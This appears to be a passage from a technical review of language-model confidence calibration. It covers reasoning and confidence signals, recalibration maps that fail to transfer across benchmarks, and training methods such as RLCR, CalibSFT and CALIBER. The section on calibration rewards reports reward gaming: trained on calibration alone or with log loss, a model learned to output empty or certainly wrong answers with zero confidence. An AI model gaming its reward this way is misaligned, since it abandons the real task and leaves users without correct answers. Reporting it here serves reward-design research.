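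### Log-probabilities and agreement move in opposite directions

The effect of reasoning also depends on the confidence signal. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images. It compared Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model prompted to reason step by step, and a version trained to reason. Its main score, the prediction rejection ratio, is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

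| Questions | Signal | Direct answer | Prompted reasoning | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | Answer probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | Agreement over ten attempts | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions) | Answer probability | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions) | Agreement over ten attempts | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
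| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | Answer probability | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | Agreement over ten attempts | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (pet breeds) | Answer probability | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (pet breeds) | Agreement over ten attempts | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

On MathVista, accuracy rose from 64% with direct answers to 80% with the version trained to reason, but the answer's probability became useless for ranking. Agreement improved on the two sets that need the most reasoning but got worse on the pet photographs, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy.

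This happens because of the saturation described earlier, in which the trace settles the answer before the model writes it. Welch and colleagues tested this on 3,900 OK-VQA questions by masking every mention of the model's answer in its trace and recomputing the answer's probability. The rejection ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 of direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The answers and their marks were the same in each case, so marking errors can't explain the recovery.

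Kumaran's results for Qwen3 235B on MMLU-Pro show a similar pattern with text. Turning on reasoning made log-probability confidence much worse at ranking answers, but made stated confidence slightly better at it.

### Why the studies disagree

Reasoning can make a model's stated confidence more informative, but the evidence comes mainly from comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models or modes, which often differ in training too. Within a model that already reasons, additional reasoning has a small and inconsistent effect on calibration. It helps most where it also raises accuracy, and can increase overconfidence where the model lacks the necessary facts.

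The table shows how each design affects what its result means.

| Study | Comparison | Answers scored | Signal | Role of accuracy | Possible effect of marking or key errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Ordinary and reasoning models | All | Stated, labelled scale | Explains much of the gain on mathematics, little on general knowledge | Small, since both models face the same keys |
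| Zeng and colleagues | Ordinary and reasoning models | All on GPQA-Diamond, attempted only on factual sets | Stated percentage | Explains most of the fall in ECE on GPQA-Diamond | Could hide some of the stronger models' discrimination |
| *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* | Chat and reasoning models | All | Stated probability | Almost none on LifeEval | None on LifeEval |
| Mei and colleagues, GPQA | Effort within a model | All | Stated percentage | Probably explains the fall in ECE | More unreadable replies at high effort could distort it |
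| Mei and colleagues, repeated errors | Effort within a model | Only questions missed at every setting | Stated percentage | None, since accuracy is always zero | Could explain part of the rise |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Effort within GPT-5 | All | Stated percentage | Explains less than half of the gain | A few wrong keys could matter |
| Han and colleagues | Successive reasoning models | All | Stated percentage | Explains part of the fall, lower confidence most of it | Could hide some of o3's discrimination |
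| Welch and colleagues | With and without reasoning | All | Answer probability and agreement | Limited, since the score mainly measures ranking | None in the masking test |

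## Carrying a recalibration or a threshold to another benchmark

Recalibration is a correction, fitted on answers marked right or wrong, that turns a signal into better calibrated confidence. It is almost certain to work on the benchmark that supplied those answers, because it was fitted to them. Users ask questions from outside that benchmark, so it matters more whether the correction, or a threshold chosen in the same way, still works elsewhere.

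### Three ways to recalibrate

Temperature scaling converts each confidence c to log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), divides them by a single number T, the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability. The evaluator chooses the T that makes the observed right and wrong answers most probable. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.80 becomes 0.67. A confidence of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is, so this method can't correct a model that states 0.5 when it is guessing among four options.

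Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, fits two numbers:

new log-odds = a × (old log-odds) + b

Changing *a* spreads the values out or pulls them together, and changing *b* moves them all up or down. A signal that isn't a probability, such as the SELFDOUBT score, can replace the original log-odds.

Both methods fail at a stated confidence of exactly 1, because its log-odds are infinite. The evaluator first has to replace it with a value such as 0.99. This replacement is often needed, because some models state 100% on most questions.

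Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. It replaces each confidence value with the accuracy observed at that value, and merges neighbouring values wherever the higher one had the lower accuracy. On the ten made-up answers used earlier, it maps 0.50 to 0, both 0.60 and 0.70 to 0.5, both 0.80 and 0.90 to 0.75, and everything from 0.95 upwards to 1. ECE on those answers falls from 0.291 to zero. But the mapping from 0.95 to 1 is based on just three answers, so the map would probably do badly on new questions.

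Temperature and logistic scaling need roughly a few hundred marked answers, because every answer helps to fit the same one or two parameters. Isotonic regression needs more, because it estimates the accuracy of each step separately. With 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten steps, the margin of error for a step with 80% accuracy is still about 8 percentage points. GPQA-Diamond is therefore too small for isotonic regression. A very accurate model also makes too few errors on it to fit the other two methods.

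A strictly increasing map can change ECE a great deal, but it does not change AUROC or selective accuracy at any coverage, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Isotonic regression creates ties, which can change AUROC. On the ten answers, it raises AUROC from 0.79 to 0.86, but only because the map was fitted to those same answers.

Temperature scaling can also change AUROC if the evaluator applies it to the probabilities of all the options instead of to a single confidence value. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.58, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14 to the four options on one question, and splits the probability on another question between two options, 0.55 and 0.45. A temperature of 2 changes the top probabilities to 0.40 and 0.53, which reverses the order of the two questions by confidence.

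### A map and a threshold that don't carry over

Suppose a model states only three confidence values, and an evaluator marks 1,000 of its answers on each of two benchmarks.

| Stated confidence | Easier benchmark: answers | Easier benchmark: accuracy | Harder benchmark: answers | Harder benchmark: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 95% | 450 | 82% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 80% | 350 | 60% |
| 0.70 | 100 | 50% | 200 | 30% |

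The evaluator fits a recalibration map on the easier benchmark. The map changes a confidence of 0.99 to 0.95, 0.90 to 0.80 and 0.70 to 0.50. On the same benchmark, the evaluator chooses a threshold that keeps only the answers with an original confidence of 0.99, for a selective accuracy of 95%. They then apply the map and the threshold to the harder benchmark without changes.

| Score | Easier, before the map | Easier, after | Harder, before the map | Harder, after |
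|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% | 64% | 64% |
| Mean confidence | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| ECE | 0.07 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Coverage at the threshold | 60% | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Selective accuracy at the threshold | 95% | 95% | 82% | 82% |

On the harder benchmark, the map reduces overconfidence by about a third, to 0.17. Of the answers that pass the threshold, 18% are wrong instead of 5%, and the threshold can't be raised because 0.99 is the highest confidence the model outputs. The signal ranks answers almost as well as on the easier benchmark, so AUROC alone would barely reflect these failures. A map fitted on the harder benchmark would leave the model underconfident by 0.16 on the easier one.

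The map fails because answers with a stated confidence of 0.99 are 95% accurate on one benchmark and 82% accurate on the other. A different mix of confidence values would not have caused this failure by itself. If accuracy at each stated confidence had been the same on both benchmarks, the harder one's mix would have given 81% accuracy, the mapped confidence would have matched it, and the threshold would still have given 95% accuracy.

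A recalibration map can also fail on another benchmark because the answer format or the error rate of the answer key differs. A model's confidence when it guesses should map to 0.25 on GPQA-Diamond but to about 0.1 on most of MMLU-Pro. If 5% of the answers in the fitting benchmark's key are wrong, the map lowers justified certainty to about 0.95, and the model will look underconfident on a benchmark with a key without errors.

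### Fitted classifiers on new benchmarks

A more elaborate correction uses a second model to read the question and the full response, then predict whether the answer is right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained two such classifiers on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The training questions were modified from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. One classifier minimised log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the other minimised squared error.

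| Questions | Accuracy of the answers | ECE, log-loss classifier | ECE, squared-error classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| GPQA | 39.5% | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.4% | 0.64 | 0.06 |

The two classifiers did almost equally well on HotpotQA, the benchmark used for fitting, but were miscalibrated in opposite directions on other benchmarks. The log-loss classifier had an ECE of 0.64 on SimpleQA. Only 12.4% of answers there were correct, so underconfidence can't explain an error that large, and the classifier's confidence must have been far too high. The squared-error classifier's confidence must have been far too low on GSM8K, where overconfidence could add at most 0.20 to the ECE. The good results on HotpotQA didn't predict either failure. On GPQA, both classifiers had an AUROC of 0.52, so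 they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

These classifiers use more information than a map that takes a single number as input, but they are also more likely to pick up features specific to the training questions. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about how temperature or logistic scaling would carry over to another benchmark.

### Rewarding calibration during training

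Another approach is to train the model itself to state better confidence. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual score for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a lucky guess stated with certainty earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

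reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as:

p² − (c − p)²

For any given answer, the reward is highest when c equals p. It is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Replacing the squared error with log loss can have the same effect, because a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence then scores better than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. In a toy guessing task, the model trained with log loss gave such wrong answers to nearly every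 question. This did not happen on HotpotQA, where its results were only slightly worse than RLCR's.

On HotpotQA, the benchmark used for training, ECE was 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after ordinary training, and the two accuracies were within a point of each other. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used an algebraically identical reward on factual questions and reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*.

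The improvement carried over only partly. Averaged over six other benchmarks, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. On CommonsenseQA, the RLCR model got 91% of the questions right but had an ECE of 0.30, at least two thirds of which must be underconfidence. The ordinarily trained model had an ECE of 0.09 there, because a model that always states high confidence looks well calibrated on easy questions.

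On GPQA, RLCR's ECE was 0.16 after training on HotpotQA and 0.10 after training on mathematics, compared with 0.60 and 0.53 for ordinary training. But its AUROCs were only 0.55 and 0.57, and its Brier scores of 0.27 and 0.26 were slightly worse than the 0.24 to 0.25 that a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would give. RLCR training lowered confidence to nearer the model's accuracy without making it much more informative about individual GPQA answers.

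A separate group, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), found a much larger failure with RLCR in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. They trained another 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured an ECE of 0.065 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but 0.517 on GPQA. The model's accuracy on GPQA was 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so unreadable answers may explain part of the result.

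### Why stated confidence stays clustered

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence value only if the model states it. Wang and colleagues, whose work on clustered confidence opened the discussion of discrimination, show how strongly this limits training. The pull on each possible value is:

probability of stating the value × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, and the model outputs a confidence of 0.95 on 98% of attempts and 0.60 on the other 2%. The pull toward the better value, 0.60, is about 0.0024. If the model output the two values equally often, the pull would be 0.031, about 13 times as strong. Training also typically compares eight attempts at each question, and 85% of these groups of eight would contain no attempt with a confidence of 0.60.

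After RLCR training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B used an average of only 16 distinct confidence values per mathematics benchmark, and the three most common values made up 68% of its responses. Its AUROC rose on the test benchmarks, from 0.72 to 0.82 on mathematics, but not on the training questions, possibly because training kept only questions with both right and wrong attempts. This excluded questions the model always got right or always got wrong, which a signal can separate by difficulty alone.

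Clustered confidence values tend to change too little from one benchmark to another. The trained model's accuracy fell by 39.1 percentage points, from 90.8% on MATH-500 to 51.8% on the harder MinervaMath, while its mean confidence fell by only 9.7 points. Given the ECEs of 0.075 and 0.231, these figures imply that the model was underconfident by about 0.07 on MATH-500 and overconfident by about 0.22 on MinervaMath, so no single shift of its confidence could have corrected both.

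### CalibSFT: spreading the values before training

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, published in September 2026, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model first attempts each of about 37,000 mathematics questions 50 times. CalibSFT then replaces the confidence stated in each attempt with the average of the question's solve rate and the attempt's correctness label (1 if correct, 0 if incorrect). If the model solves a question 70% of the time, correct attempts get a target confidence of 0.85 and incorrect ones 0.35. The average target over all attempts is still 0.70.

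Most questions are very easy or very hard for the model, so 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1. CalibSFT therefore selects 349 examples for each of 100 target values. For incorrect attempts, it trains the model only on which confidence to state, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate their reasoning.

The table shows the effect of adding CalibSFT before RLCR, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight non-mathematics benchmarks. Neither group includes BBH, GPQA or MMLU-Pro.

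| Benchmarks | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.824 |
| Mathematics | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.128 | 0.863 |
| Other | RLCR | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.311 | 0.694 |
| Other | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.232 | 0.713 |

The model now used about 87 distinct confidence values per mathematics benchmark instead of 16. The correlation between its mean confidence and its accuracy across benchmarks rose from 0.77 to 0.96 on the mathematics sets and from 0.51 to 0.73 on the others, though each correlation was computed from only eight benchmarks. On MinervaMath, ECE fell from 0.231 to 0.120.

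The gain outside mathematics is mostly in calibration, since AUROC rose by only 0.02. Large errors remain, such as an ECE of 0.36 on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions of which the model answered a quarter correctly. A user who expected the good mathematics results to hold on WebQuestions would be badly misled.

### CALIBER: a transfer test on GPQA-Diamond

*CALIBER*, a June 2026 paper from Cohere Labs, trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. The reward compares the first value with the model's solve rate on the question, and the second with whether the answer is correct. The researchers trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They chose the best saved version of each model using mathematics results alone, then tested it unchanged on other benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, each model attempted every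 question 12 times with the options shuffled.

The table gives results for the confidence stated after reasoning, with the Brier score of a constant confidence for comparison.

| Model | Training reward | ECE, mathematics | ECE, GPQA-Diamond | Brier score, GPQA-Diamond | Constant | AUROC, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.609 | 0.237 | 0.503 |
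| 7B | RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.265 | 0.237 | 0.601 |
| 7B | CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.236 | 0.585 |
| 30B | Correctness only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.399 | 0.240 | 0.503 |
| 30B | RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.618 |
| 30B | CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.244 | 0.731 |

The 30B result is the best example of transfer among these studies. Its ECE of 0.025 is close to what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance, and its Brier score is clearly better than the constant's. The 7B model's confidence was at a reasonable level on GPQA-Diamond but was of little use for identifying which answers were right.

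The same 30B checkpoint had an ECE of 0.111 on TriviaQA and 0.399 on SimpleQA, where it got 5% of the questions right. So the success on GPQA-Diamond doesn't mean its confidence can be trusted on a new benchmark. The researchers also discarded malformed and endlessly repetitive responses before scoring, which may have removed some failures that a user would see.

Swapping the two targets, to test whether matching each confidence to its own target mattered, raised ECE on GPQA-Diamond from 0.025 to 0.143 for the 30B model and from 0.093 to 0.123 for the 7B model. The 30B increase may not be due to the swap alone, because the swapped version seems to have spent 400 of its 500 training steps in a preliminary stage that took only 100 steps for the 30B CALIBER model.

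### What trained confidence measures on unfamiliar questions

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) offers an explanation for these mixed results. The researchers trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on a question before answering it, then tested them. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (in four-option and ten-option versions), a set of medical exams, and simple arithmetic. Training and test questions came from different categories.

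The models answered directly, without reasoning, so their accuracy on a question was simply the probability they gave the correct option. The study also measured output consistency, which is high when one option gets nearly all the probability:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. If a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

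Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, a probe reading their internal activations reached 0.73 on the test questions. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, trained confidence followed accuracy more closely than it followed consistency, but on new MMLU-Pro and medical topics it followed consistency more closely. The same was true of models trained on arithmetic when Yax and colleagues tested them on MMLU-Pro or the medical exams.

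Consistency is useful on unfamiliar questions because a model that keeps choosing the same option is often right. It fails when the model keeps choosing the same wrong option, and trained confidence was far too high on many such questions. A harder benchmark is likely to contain more of them, which would lower the accuracy at a given confidence, as in the example of the failed map. Some of these apparent errors on MMLU-Pro may be correct answers marked wrong because the answer key is mistaken.

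The study covers small models that answered without reasoning, and it used a trained probe to estimate confidence instead of asking the models to state it. A long reasoning trace might reveal some of the errors that consistency misses, so the finding may not hold fully for reasoning models.

### A test that measures transfer

An evaluator can test transfer by fitting a recalibration map or threshold on one benchmark and reporting how it performs, unchanged, on another. MMLU-Pro is good for fitting because it has enough questions for any of the three recalibration methods. GPQA-Diamond's three sciences are also in MMLU-Pro, while BBH's puzzles are mostly less similar, so testing on both shows how performance changes as the questions become less like those used for fitting. The evaluator should also run the test in reverse where the data allow, because a map that causes overconfidence in one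 direction may cause underconfidence in the other.

Before looking at any correctness labels from the test benchmark, the evaluator fixes the recalibration map and the threshold, along with the prompt, confidence scale, token limit and sampling settings. Changing the scale from percentages to labelled levels, for instance, would invalidate the map. If calibration training replaces the map, the evaluator also chooses the checkpoint before seeing the labels.

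The evaluator then scores the same test answers before and after applying the recalibration map. The report should give signed overconfidence, ECE and the Brier score both times, along with the constant-confidence Brier score. It should also list AUROC, and the coverage and selective accuracy at the frozen threshold, next to the same figures from the fitting benchmark. Fitting a second map on half of the test benchmark and scoring it on the other half shows how much of the remaining error a map fitted on that benchmark could have removed.

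GPQA-Diamond can reveal only large failures of a threshold. If 120 of its 198 questions pass the threshold, a selective accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a fall to 82% but not a fall to 92%. Detecting a shift in overall confidence takes less data. In the worked example, marking 100 answers from the harder benchmark would give the model's accuracy there to within about 9 points, which is enough to detect the remaining overconfidence of 0.17 and make a first correction to b in the logistic formula.
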